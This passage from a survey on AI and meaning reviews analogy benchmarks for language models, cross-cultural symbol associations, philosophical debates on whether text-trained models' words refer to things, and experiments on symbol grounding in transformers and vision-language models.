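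The table shows how often people, GPT-4 and a program that compares sentence vectors chose the right story. Guessing would give 50%. The item about Johnny belongs in the last row.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Sentence vectors | GPT-4 (2023) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar surface | Different surface | 84.3% | 94.0% | 98.6% |
| Similar surface | Similar surface | 71.5% | 92.5% | 97.2% |
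| Different surface | Different surface | 12.6% | 57.1% | 96.8% |
| Different surface | Similar surface | 1.0% | 29.1% | 91.4% |

GPT-4 did almost as well as people when the correct story also resembled the base story on the surface, and worse than guessing when the wrong story resembled it more. The human scores come from two research assistants who each judged 30 items per row, so differences of a few points mean little. The vector program's 1.0% is partly a result of how the test was made. For correct answers that differed on the surface, Sourati and colleagues used the same program to pick the story that shared the base story's proverb but was farthest from it.

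A solver could therefore score very well in the last row just by choosing the less similar story. Such a solver would fail the first row, so only good scores in all four rows are convincing.

Newer models do much better on these stories. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 a base story and 20 others, and asked them to rate how parallel each one was to the base story from 0 to 10. Each model rated a story with the same proverb higher than one with a different proverb in about 89% of comparisons. Two small Llama models did so in 45% and 49%, no better than guessing.

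The 89% cannot go into the table as a new column, because McGovern and colleagues mixed stories that looked similar with stories that looked different. A model could get many of these comparisons right by resemblance alone, but it could not easily reach 89% that way if it failed most items like Johnny's. Running GPT-5.2 or Astra on the four rows separately would be an easy way to settle this.

Small models still rely on surface similarity when matching stories. In *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two models with eight billion parameters. When asked directly, the models chose the analogous story between 41% and 52% of the time if its surface details differed from those of the original story.

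The researchers then built a program based on Gentner's idea that an analogy matches one system of relations with another. A language model first splits each story into events and relabels them in more general terms. For example, it labels "Johnny had too many projects" as a "tasks workload", a struggle and the main event of the story. The program pairs the events of the two stories so that their labels match as closely as possible.

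With the general labels, the program found the right story in 46% to 47% of the harder items, up from 20% to 24% without them. This is still slightly worse than guessing. The labels seem to have removed the program's bias toward the wrong story without helping it much to recognise the right one.

### Same events, different causes

Two stories can illustrate the same proverb without sharing a plot. In one pair from the collection, the first story is about a person who remembers founding a business, cries over the hardships and regrets nothing. The second is about Lily, a young presenter who wins respect through the obstacles she faces. Both illustrate the idea that hardship makes people stronger, but the first hardly has a plot. To match them, a model only needs to recognise the moral in each, which people have written about for centuries. The stories have also been public for years, so a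 model may have seen some of them beside their proverbs.

Dedre Gentner and her colleagues wrote an older set of 18 problems that is harder to solve this way. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), the two candidate stories in each problem have the same actors, objects and events, and differ only in what causes what. Suppose the base story is Eve's expulsion from Eden. In one candidate, a girl picks a forbidden flower, so the king banishes her. In the other, the king banishes the girl, so she picks the forbidden flower. Anyone who follows the plot can tell which candidate matches, but counting words such as "forbidden" and "banish" doesn't help because both stories contain them.

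*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that people reliably chose the right story in story-analogy problems when its characters and setting differed from those of the base story, but GPT-3 did not score reliably above chance. In *StoryAnalogy* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT correctly answered about 30% of multiple-choice questions about story analogies, while people correctly answered over 85%. Both studies tested early models, so their results don't show what current models can do.

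The design with swapped causes is most worth reviving. The eighteen published problems are too few, and current models may have been trained on them, but it would be easy to write several hundred new ones with morals that no proverb expresses. If a model chose the right cause in those, it would probably not be relying on recall.

### Symbols that rest on custom

Cultural symbols need a different test, because nobody can infer a convention without prior knowledge. Painters identify Saint Catherine of Alexandria by a wheel because, in her legend, the emperor condemned her to die on one. A viewer who doesn't know the legend sees only a woman with a wheel. An art historian who names Catherine is recalling a documented link, so a model should not be marked down merely for doing the same.

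A learner can infer how to apply a convention to something new. Christian artists often show martyrs with whatever tortured or killed them, such as Saint Lawrence with a gridiron. A model that has stored only separate pairs of saints and objects could name Catherine and Lawrence. A model that has learned the custom could also read the legend of an invented saint who was crushed under a loom, then pick her out from a row of painted figures by the loom beside her. The chimpanzees Sherman and Austin passed a similar test with new lexigrams.

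The test should also include a picture of a woman standing beside a cartwheel in a farmyard. CLIP's unit for Christian imagery has learned which things go together, but a model relying on that kind of association could mistake the woman for Saint Catherine. It would also help to repeat the test with written descriptions of the pictures, since the results for o3 suggest that a model may have the right idea but fail because it cannot make out the details in a picture.

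Visual metaphors leave more to inference. If a poster shows a cigarette as the barrel of a gun, the viewer has to infer that the cigarette is dangerous like a gun, but not made of metal. People select relevant features in the same way when they compare the atom to the solar system. But the cigarette image is a cliché, and a model could have learned its explanation from captions. A library drawn as a beehive would be a better test. The model could be asked to choose between an answer about shared structure (many workers fill a common store) and one about appearance (both have rows of small compartments).

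### Whose associations?

Some symbols mean different things in different places. Brides in much of Europe usually wear white, but in China people traditionally wear it to mourn. The question of what white stands for has no single right answer, and a model's first answer depends on whose writing it learned from.

Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, measured how much associations differ between 35 languages. They trained word vectors separately on each language's Wikipedia articles. They then calculated the distance between the vectors for pairs of words, such as "sun" and "earth", in each language and checked whether the same pairs were close in different languages.

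Languages were most alike in how words from the same domain relate to one another. Foods cluster together in most languages, and so do body parts and spiritual beings. Languages were much less alike in how one domain relates to another, such as astronomy to religion. They were more alike for concrete words than for abstract ones, and more alike if their speakers lived near one another or had similar cultures.

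This matters for symbols because a symbol often joins two domains, as the apple joins food to sin and white joins colour to death. If the links between domains vary most, a model that has learned one language's associations may correctly identify what an apple is but not what it stands for in other cultures. This is still a prediction, because the study used simple word vectors rather than current language models and did not examine symbols directly.

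Wikipedia articles in different languages cover different subjects, which could explain some of the variation. Lewis and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on essays that 38,500 people wrote for a test of English as a foreign language. The pattern held even though the essays answered the same questions. Even high-scoring essays contained traces of the writer's first language, which the researchers call "semantic accents". So a model trained only on English would still learn from writers with different associations, in proportion to how much each group writes.

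To find out whose associations a model has, we can give it a cue word many times and compare its answers with people's. Suppose that, given the cue "white", half of one group answers "wedding", half of another answers "funeral", and everyone else in both groups answers "snow". The groups then overlap by 50%, the share of answers they have in common. A model that learned equally from both might answer "snow" half the time, "wedding" a quarter of the time and "funeral" a quarter of the time. It would overlap with each group by 75%, more than the groups overlap with each other, even though its mix of answers matches neither group's.

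If nine-tenths of the training text came from the first group, the model would say "wedding" 45% of the time and "funeral" 5%. Its answers would overlap with the first group's by 95% and with the second's by 55%. A single score against people in general would hide this difference, so each group needs its own score. Researchers should also repeat the cue in Chinese, or after a sentence about a family in mourning in Taipei. If the answers shifted towards the second group's, the model would have learned which associations belong to which people, and if not, it would have learned only a blend of both groups' answers.

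## Can words learned from text refer to things in the world?

When a language model writes that Newton watched an apple fall, readers take the sentence to be about Newton and an apple, but they might be supplying that meaning themselves. If ants crawling over a beach happened to trace the word "apple" in the sand, the trail would mean nothing until somebody read it. Philosophers disagree about whether a model's sentences are any different from the ants' trail.

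Whether words learned from text can refer to things is a narrower question than whether models understand language. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) call meaning "intrinsic" if it doesn't depend on an outside reader's interpretation. They argue that some models have states and outputs with intrinsic meaning, but they don't claim that the models know what their words mean. Reference also differs from truth, since "Newton discovered America" is false but still about Newton.

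### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. The argument is roughly this:

1. A system that has only symbols can connect each symbol only with other symbols.
2. Symbols refer to things only if some of them have a connection to something other than symbols.
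3. So the symbols in such a system refer to nothing, except in the minds of the people who use it.

Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem*, with programs that apply rules to symbols in mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the version for neural networks the *vector grounding problem*. Replacing symbols with vectors doesn't solve it, because knowing that two vectors are close doesn't reveal what either is about.

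Not every word needs its own connection to the world. Suppose a tiny dictionary defines a seed as what a plant grows from, a plant as what grows from a seed, and a fruit as the part of a plant that holds seeds. The first two definitions are circular, but someone who has been shown some seeds, and who knows words like "grow" and "part", can work out what the other two words mean. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues looked for the smallest sets of words that could be used to define all the others in real dictionaries. About 1% of the words were enough, and many different sets would do.

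So grounding a language might take only a few hundred or a few thousand words, but it takes at least some. Harnad thought these words had to be connected to the world through the senses and action. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he argued that ChatGPT doesn't understand language because it lacks this connection. He also said he was surprised by how much it could do, and suggested that regularities in language at such a large scale partly make up for the missing connection.

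The usual reply is that the text models learn from is unlike a dictionary, because people write about things that have happened to them, and those events affect how the words are arranged. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people tend to narrate events in the order they happened, and that words for closely related things tend to appear close together. Relations among words therefore partly mirror relations among things. This could explain how a model learns from text that apples fall and rot, but it doesn't show that the model's word "apple" refers to apples, since something else might fit the same pattern of relations.

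Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a more vivid argument in 2020. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and answers one of the islanders itself. It has never seen a coconut or anything else the messages mention. Their reasoning was as follows:

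1. The octopus has access only to the form of the messages.
2. Meaning is a relation between that form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.
3. So the octopus can't learn meaning from the messages, however many it intercepts, and neither can a model trained only on text.

Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to give itself away, because it could manage small talk but would fail when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult or fight off a bear. That prediction now looks wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so in their version of the story the islanders might never notice the switch.

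The philosophical claim could still be true even though the prediction failed, but it is now harder to test. If even a perfect octopus would mean nothing by its messages, no conversation could show that a model means something. In 2022, language-processing researchers were surveyed on a related question, and about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*).

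Many current systems also get feedback from the world, beyond what they could learn by listening to a cable. For example, a software agent that deletes a file and then can't open it has received feedback on its use of the words "delete" and "file". Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the octopus argument. They add that the feedback mostly reaches the model as more text, and changes the model's weights only if developers use a record of it for further training.

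Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy made a more psychological case in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, which first appeared in 2020. They argued that people's words express desires, goals and beliefs, and draw on perception and action, whereas models' words depended too heavily on patterns in text. For example, a model that prints "I'm thirsty" doesn't have the desire for a drink that usually leads a person to say it.

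Part of this complaint is out of date, since vision-language models can now describe what is in front of a camera. The part about desires still applies, but it concerns whether a model means things *as people do*. A model could refer to water without feeling thirst, just as someone who has never wanted an apple can talk about apples.

### Do words need a speaker's intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach the most sweeping negative conclusion, by a short argument:

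1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models can't have intentions of the right kind.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

To argue that intentions are needed, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman called Sita who sees something in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a piece of sports equipment. Her listeners can see this and assume that she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, what she had in mind determined what she said, even though another reading was true and more natural for her audience.

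They extend this to all words, because any string of letters could mean anything under some convention. A speaker has to adopt one set of conventions, as a British visitor does when she calls the trunk of a car "the boot". This doesn't require a conscious decision, because the intention can be implicit. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, that means roughly that a speaker says "bat" because of her concept of the animal rather than her concept of the equipment.

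Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against language models depends partly on how the models process text. Tokens often don't match meaningful words, and each token has a fixed number. They claim that "bat" therefore gets the same vector whether it refers to the animal or the sports equipment, so nothing inside the model could determine which one the word means.

This is true only of the vector that enters the first layer. Later layers adjust it to the preceding text, so "bat" in a conversation about cricket has a different vector from "bat" in a conversation about caves. If one of these vectors led the model to write about wings and the other about wickets, and swapping the vectors also switched what the model wrote, the model would have something much like the implicit intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe. They could reply that the vectors still represent only patterns of words,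 not animals or equipment. But their argument would then depend on the vector grounding problem, and the ambiguity of "bat" would add little to it.

They also have to explain why outputs without meaning are so useful. They suggest that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the words and choose the interpretation most likely to be informative. They call the result *ersatz meaning*. When a chatbot writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly, readers take "bat" to mean the animal. An awkward consequence is that a chatbot that gives the wrong dose for a medicine hasn't, strictly speaking, stated anything false, but only produced words that readers interpret as a false statement.

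### Can relations between words be enough?

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) question whether meaning requires a connection to things in the first place. They favour a *conceptual role* theory, on which the meaning of a concept lies largely in how it relates to other concepts. Their argument can be put like this:

1. What a concept means depends largely on its relations to other concepts.
2. A model can learn many of these relations from text.
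3. So a model can learn much of what its words mean.

The theory works best for words that don't name anything people can point to. Van Duijn and colleagues give "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples. "And" is an even clearer case, because someone who accepts "A and B" exactly when they accept both A and B seems to know everything about the word.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object even to this example. An AND gate, an electrical component that produces a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high, follows the same pattern as "and". But it could be part of a burglar alarm, and nobody would say that the alarm means anything by it. The pattern amounts to the concept "and" only if A and B are statements, and the dispute is over whether a model makes statements.

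The objection shows that a pattern of relations isn't enough by itself, but relations can still contribute a lot, and they matter more for some concepts than for others. To know what "forbidden" means, one has to know that somebody forbids, that somebody else might disobey, and that punishment may follow. A model could learn most of this from stories. It would then understand much of what makes both Eve's apple and Pandora's box forbidden, even if it lacked whatever connects the word "apple" to the fruit. But relational knowledge alone can't pick out the apple on a particular table. Words need help from outside language to do that, as Peirce's travellers found with "that house".

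### Borrowing reference from a community

People often refer to things they have never encountered. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) use the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano as an example. Suppose Lucy first reads his name on an unreliable web page, which credits him with proving the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, since Kurt Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, although her only belief about him is wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the history of the name does the work:

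1. A person can refer to something by using a word picked up from a community that already uses it, without having met the thing or knowing much about it.
2. Language models pick up their words from text that such communities have written.
3. So a model's words can refer to the same things as the community's words.

This directly answers the octopus argument. The messages in the cable were more than mere forms because their words already had a history of use by people who had seen coconuts.

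Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that to borrow a name, a speaker must intend to go on using it as others do. The philosopher Saul Kripke, who did much to develop this account of names, observed that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed the name's reference. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that some such intention may be necessary, but they think it would have to be so slight that most speakers couldn't describe it. They see no clear argument that models can't have it.

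History alone does not seem to be enough, because a parrot can also pick up the word "Peano" from people. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts that models can inherit reference but thinks that a chain of use alone is too simple an account of it. We judge whether other people are referring to Paris by what they can do with the word, such as telling Paris in France from Paris in Texas, answering questions, and accepting corrections. Rhee suggests that this pattern, called a *referential profile*, might be what else is needed, and argues that training on text can store a version of it in a model's weights. Unlike a parrot, which has only the history, a large language model has at least part of both.

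Hattiangadi and Schoubye test the role of history in another way. They imagine a community whose language has English grammar but completely different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and produce the same outputs. They use this to argue against the suggestion that models preserve meaning roughly as a photocopier does.

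The example assumes a great deal, because what people talk about affects the patterns in their text. If "apple" meant "brick", people would rarely write that apples rot, unless "rot" and many other words had changed to match. If we grant the example anyway, it shows that a model's weights alone can't determine what its words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept this, because on their view the two identical models' words would refer to different things, just as two people can use the same name for different friends.

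### Five meanings of "grounding"

Part of the trouble is that "grounding" has several meanings. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and something in the world | "Apple" picks out apples |
| Sensorimotor | A word and representations from the senses or movement | "Apple" calls up the sight of the fruit or the act of biting it |
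| Relational | A word and other words | "Apple" is linked to "fruit" and "orchard" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations | Both take "the apple" to mean the green one |
| Epistemic | A word and stored information | A program looks up "apple" in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem (with a possible exception for words such as "and"). The other kinds of grounding connect one representation with another, which leaves open how any of them connects with the world. This applies even to Harnad's own solution. A mental image of an apple is also a representation, so linking the word to the image does not explain what makes the image about apples.

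One account of referential grounding draws on a family of philosophical theories about how brain states represent things. On these theories, a state must first carry information about something because of a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire. This condition is easy to meet, since every effect carries some information about its cause. The state must also have the function of carrying that information, which means that evolution or learning preserved it because it did so. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive. Some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges in the same way, so they misrepresent what is there when an illusion triggers them. Smoke can't misrepresent anything, which is why it doesn't represent fire in the required sense.

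Language models can meet the causal condition through people. Most of us know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet we can still talk about it. A model's connection to uranium is similar, except that all of its connections to the world are of this kind.

The function is harder to establish because a model's basic training rewards it only for predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on a later stage called *preference tuning*, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Suppose these people always prefer the more accurate answer. If one answer says that apple seeds can release cyanide and another denies it, they choose the first, which is true. Training then strengthens the internal states that helped produce that answer. Over many such comparisons, those states acquire the function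 of tracking facts about the world, even if they sometimes fail.

More tentatively, they argue that predicting text can sometimes have the same effect. There are far more descriptions than situations, so a network may predict more efficiently if it tracks the situation being described. They expect this only in limited areas, such as board game records, where researchers have found some evidence for it.

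The argument from preference tuning has a gap, because judges reward what they *believe* to be true. If most of them think that astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China, training will favour that answer. The states it strengthens might then have the function of tracking what judges will accept, rather than facts about the wall. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the states have the function of tracking the world but fail in this case, as the edge detectors do. Researchers could test this by examining a model's internal states on questions where the truth and common opinion differ, to see which one the states follow.

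Another objection, from the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, is that it would be odd for a fairly minor stage of training to give a model's words meaning when the model is already impressive before that stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning and ability are separate matters, since a simple animal can have states that represent food and a complicated machine can produce impressive results without representing anything.

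They accept a stranger consequence. If a model's random weights happened to match a trained model's exactly, the two would give the same answers to every question. But on this theory, the accidental copy's words would refer to nothing, because no training gave its states a function. Referential grounding in this sense depends on a model's past, so two models can differ in it even if they behave identically.

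### Why pictures and robots don't settle it

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that referential grounding requires neither images nor a body, since a model trained on text can meet both conditions. They also conclude that having images or a body is not enough. CLIP learns from photographs, but it is trained only to match them with captions, and the researchers doubt that this gives its states the function of representing the world. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps, which the robot carries out. The robot's success or failure does not change the language model's weights, so the body adds nothing to the grounding of the model's words. If developers instead train a model on the results of a robot's actions, training favours internal states that help the robot with tasks such as grasping a cup, which gives those states a function in the world.

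The verdict on CLIP seems too harsh. A caption usually matches a photograph because the photograph shows what the caption describes, so a network that recognises apples will be better at matching captions to photographs. This is much like the argument that a network predicts text better if it tracks the situation the text describes. If prediction can produce grounding as a side effect, matching presumably can too.

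The general point about bodies is more convincing, and it does not depend on this theory. Contact with the world matters only if it changes the states that the model uses, and a camera or an arm doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Getting round the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) take a position between the two camps. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, they argue that models bypass the grounding problem without solving it, because they learn from text that already has meaning for the people who wrote it.

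They compare two routes from a question to an answer. Someone in a situation *h*, with certain knowledge and a certain question, can read reliable sources and draw conclusions from them. Or the person can put the question to a model and interpret its output. Let P_human(h) be the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from the sources, and P_AI(h) the set of claims that the user takes from the model's output. The model's answer is sound if every claim in it also belongs to the human set:

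P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

A *hallucination* is any claim in the model's set that is not in the human set. It can be true, because an unsupported guess is sometimes right. If reliable sources share an error, a model that repeats it isn't hallucinating.

The definition also shows why vague questions are risky. A cricketer and a wildlife carer could use the same words to ask a model how to look after a bat in winter, but their situations differ. Advice to rub it with linseed oil is sound only for the cricketer. If the model does not know who is asking, it has to stick to claims that belong to both human sets to be safe, such as advice to keep the bat away from a hot radiator.

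In the diagram of the two routes, people also have a direct connection from experience to the world. The model does not, and according to Floridi and colleagues, this is why its apparent grasp of meaning derives from ours. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept nearly all of this, since they too think that people supply the connection to the world. But they hold that a borrowed connection is enough for reference, as it is when Lucy talks about Peano.

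### Peirce's readers disagree

Writers who use Peirce's three kinds of sign have come to opposite conclusions about language models. Levin (2026) argues in *Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science* that generative AI works by indices, building on an earlier proposal by Leif Weatherby and Brian Justie. Training sets the vector for "king" according to how the word occurs with others, such as "throne" and "crown", in millions of texts; nobody assigns it by convention. Levin regards this as a real causal connection, like the wind's effect on a weathercock, though he concedes that it is statistical rather than physical.

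Legg argues in *Peirce and Generative AI*, a draft chapter, that language models lack robust indices to objects. On Peirce's account, a sign gets its meaning from how a community goes on using it. Legg imagines discovering a bright pink beetle and naming it. The name becomes a real sign only if others take it up, apply it to more beetles, and correct the first descriptions. Models learn rich associations between words, but Legg argues that without robust indices, objects can't correct those associations, and that logic doesn't constrain them enough.

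Legg and Levin disagree less than they seem to, because they have different objects in mind. The vector for "king" is plausibly an index of how people use the word, but it is not an index of any king. A weathercock turns when the wind turns, but if a king dies, the vector does not change until someone writes about the death and the model is retrained. Legg is concerned with connections to the things themselves, and Levin's argument supplies only an indirect one, through other people's writing. Legg's point about logic is a separate factual claim, and recent models' success at working out unfamiliar rules is evidence against a strong version of it.

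Legg's account also conflicts with Hattiangadi and Schoubye's. She denies that the producer's private intention determines what a sign means, so a model's lack of intentions wouldn't by itself make its words meaningless. Their meaning would depend on whether the model takes part in their continuing use and correction.

In Deacon's hierarchy, symbols rest on indices and indices on icons. His theory allows two answers to whether a model trained only on text can refer to things, depending on whether each user of a language has to build the lower levels or whether it is enough that somebody did. Sherman and Austin, the chimpanzees whose training he took as his main evidence, learned to pair lexigrams with food before they learned how the lexigrams fitted together. A model trained only on text learns how words fit together without first pairing them with things, so it appears to have symbols without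 the lower levels. But Deacon also held that, once the system exists, relations between words keep a word's reference in place, as they do for "unicorn".

### Which disagreements are about facts?

People who agree about everything a software agent does when it deletes a file can still disagree about whether its word "file" is grounded, because they define grounding differently. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) defines grounding as giving symbols consistent meanings based on things outside the symbols, and allows those things to be digital. By this definition, the agent's word is grounded if the agent can act on files and observe what happens. By Harnad's standard it isn't, because the agent has no senses or body. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, what happens to the file affects the model's grounding only if it also affects the model's training.

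Floridi and colleagues' dispute with Mandelkern and Linzen is also largely verbal, since both sides say the connection to the world comes from people. The question of whether reference requires an intention or a history of training is harder to classify. It is partly about which theory best explains clear human cases, such as Sita's bat and Lucy's Peano. But examining a model's weights could not settle it, because the accidental copy would have the same weights as the trained model.

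Other disagreements are about facts, and a shared definition wouldn't settle them. People can disagree about whether a model has separate internal states for the two kinds of bat, and whether those states control what it writes next. They can also disagree about whether preference tuning makes a model's states follow the truth or only the judges' opinions, and whether the relations it has learned from text match those in the world closely or only in places. Whether acting in the world improves a model's representations is also unresolved, and Van Duijn and colleagues know of no study that has tested this for software agents.

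## What have experiments on grounding found?

A network trained often enough on a word and a scene together learns to use the scene to predict the word. It is less clear whether the network needs such pairs. Word vectors and picture vectors form partly similar patterns, so some researchers hope that a machine could match words with things just by comparing the patterns. So far this has worked for small sets of familiar objects, and recent results suggest that the patterns match mainly at the level of broad categories.

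### Learning to name what is in a scene

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) followed the link between word and scene as it formed during training. Their main data came from CHILDES, a collection of conversations with young children in which the transcribers also noted what was happening. For example, a note might record that a child takes a book from her mother, and someone might then say "a book".

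A network could deal with this by copying the word "book" from the note. To prevent that, Wu and colleagues gave every word two tokens, one for descriptions of the scene and one for speech. At the start of training, the two tokens for "book" are no more related than "book" and "giraffe", so the network has to learn the connection from the data.

To test the connection, the researchers described a scene in which a child asks for a new book, followed by the spoken words "I love this". They then measured how unexpected the spoken word "book" was as the next word. Their measure is *surprisal*, which is high when the network gives a word w a low probability in a context c:

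s(w | c) = −log P(w | c)

Next, they put something else in the scene, such as a toy, and measured the surprisal of "book" again. The *grounding information gain* of a word v is the average difference:

G(v) = (1/N) Σ_n (1/M) Σ_{u≠v} [ s(v_speech | c_n(u_scene)) − s(v_speech | c_n(v_scene)) ]

Here c_n is a template with a gap for the object in the scene, and u is any other noun that could fill the gap. The test used 100 common nouns, including "apple", so each word had M = 99 competitors. Each word had N = 10 templates, which the networks never saw in training. If a network gave the spoken word "apple" a probability of 8% after a scene with an apple and 1% after any other scene, the gain would be log(8), or about 2.1 in natural logarithms. A gain of zero would mean the object in the scene made no difference.

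The researchers trained three kinds of network from scratch. Transformers and Mamba-2 learned the link, but LSTMs showed almost no gain. LSTMs, an older design, and Mamba-2, a newer one, both carry a summary of the text forward as they read. Wu and colleagues suggest that an LSTM compresses what it has read too much to retrieve a particular object later. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mamba-2 also compresses its input, although its summary can hold much more.

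Wu and colleagues also asked whether the gain merely reflected how often a word's two tokens occurred in the same stretch of training data. In transformers and Mamba-2, these counts predicted the gain fairly well early in training and less well later, while the gain kept growing. The researchers conclude that co-occurrence can't fully explain the result. The raw counts clearly can't, but co-occurrence is the only evidence the network gets that the two tokens belong together. Once it has been trained on a pair often enough, further examples may add little, and the counts would then predict the gain less well even if the network had learned only an association.

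The attention heads provide better evidence. In a 12-layer transformer, the researchers looked for heads that carried information from the object in the scene to the position just before the predicted word. They found about seven of these *aggregate heads* per prompt on average, mostly in the middle layers. Switching them off raised the average surprisal of the right word from 4.77 to 5.62, whereas switching off the same number of random heads left it almost unchanged, at 4.76. If surprisal was measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the word's typical probability fell by more than half when the aggregate heads were off. So the network was using the scene, partly through these heads.

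One objection is that the scene in this experiment is still text, so the network has linked one symbol with another, which is only relational grounding. Wu and colleagues accept that the experiment can be read as a study of how symbols are bound together.

They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them. The DINOv2 encoder, which was trained without text, turned each photograph into a set of vectors that went directly into a new transformer. To make comparison photographs without the object, they used an image generator to repaint the part that contained it. The transformer again assigned the right word a higher probability, and so a lower surprisal, when the object was present, though the effect was smaller. Switching off heads that carried information from the object's part of the photograph raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random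 heads raised it to 8.11.

This largely answers the objection, since any link between the pictures and the words must have formed in the new network. Such a link counts as sensorimotor grounding. It may also be referential on Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, since training apparently strengthened these heads because they carried information about what was in the picture. But the network was not good at naming things. A surprisal of 7.69 means it typically gave the right word a probability of about 1 in 2,200, partly because many other words could follow a question such as "what is it?". Wu and colleagues also found similar heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-sized vision-language model, but did not systematically test them by switching them off.

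### What do images add to text?

Models trained only on text seem to be worst at capturing the aspects of concepts that depend on the body. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Qihui Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The ratings covered features such as how emotional a word is, how strongly people experience what it refers to through sight or smell, and how much they use their hands or feet with it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features that don't involve the senses or movement, less close on sensory features, and furthest away on movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people's ratings on visual features.

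These ratings are indirect evidence about sensorimotor grounding, because a text-only model could learn from books that people pick apples by hand and give the right rating without ever having picked one. The gap does suggest that people leave much sensorimotor detail out of their writing, perhaps because readers already know it.

Images seem to add much less to a model's knowledge of categories. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) used text-only questions to compare seven language models with versions of the same models further trained with images. For example, a model might read that a dog is on a surfboard and then have to say whether the scene contains any mammals. It got credit only if it also answered correctly for each of four wrong categories, such as fruit, in place of mammals.

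Six of the seven image-trained models did better than their text-only partners. But most pairs did about equally well when the researchers simply asked whether a cat is an animal. The models' word vectors also showed nearly the same hierarchy of categories before and after image training, with correlations of at least 0.95 between partners. Qin and colleagues conclude that image training helps models use the information about categories they already have. In the one pair they examined more closely, the image-trained model was more likely to answer correctly when its vector for "dog" in the description was close to its vector for "mammal" in the question. They note that this correlation doesn't show what caused the better answers.

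Practice, rather than the images themselves, may explain the improvement. Training with images usually includes a lot of practice at answering questions about scenes, which is what this test requires. The researchers checked that the models had not memorised the answers by testing them without the descriptions, and most did little better than chance. But practice could still have made a model better at this type of question. To separate the two explanations, someone could give a language model the same further training with a written description in place of each image.

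In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowledge from text carries over to pictures. They connected the image encoder DINOv2 to small Qwen3 language models. They kept both parts fixed and trained only a projector, a small network that turns the encoder's vectors into inputs for the language model. The training questions asked about specific things, such as "Is there a parrot in this image?". In the strictest version, the questions never mentioned any of 53 broader categories, such as birds.

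The combined model still recognised birds in new photographs at well above chance. When the researchers replaced the language model's learned weights with random ones, the combined model's performance on the broader categories fell close to chance. The knowledge that parrots are birds must therefore have come from text, and the model needed only a link between pictures and the word "parrot" to apply it. This is much like Harnad's dictionary, in which a learner who knows what some words stand for can work out others from their definitions.

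However, Xu and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the training pictures in two ways and showed that the model was not simply applying the rule that every parrot is a bird. The last column of the table gives the result when training never mentioned the broader categories.

| Pictures shown for "crow" and "cardinal" | Average similarity within a broader category | Could the model recognise broader categories? |
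|---|---|---|
| Crows and cardinals | 0.27 | Yes |
| Other birds, such as penguins and eagles | 0.27 | Yes, about equally well |
| Unrelated things, such as kayaks and hummus | 0.12 | No better than chance |

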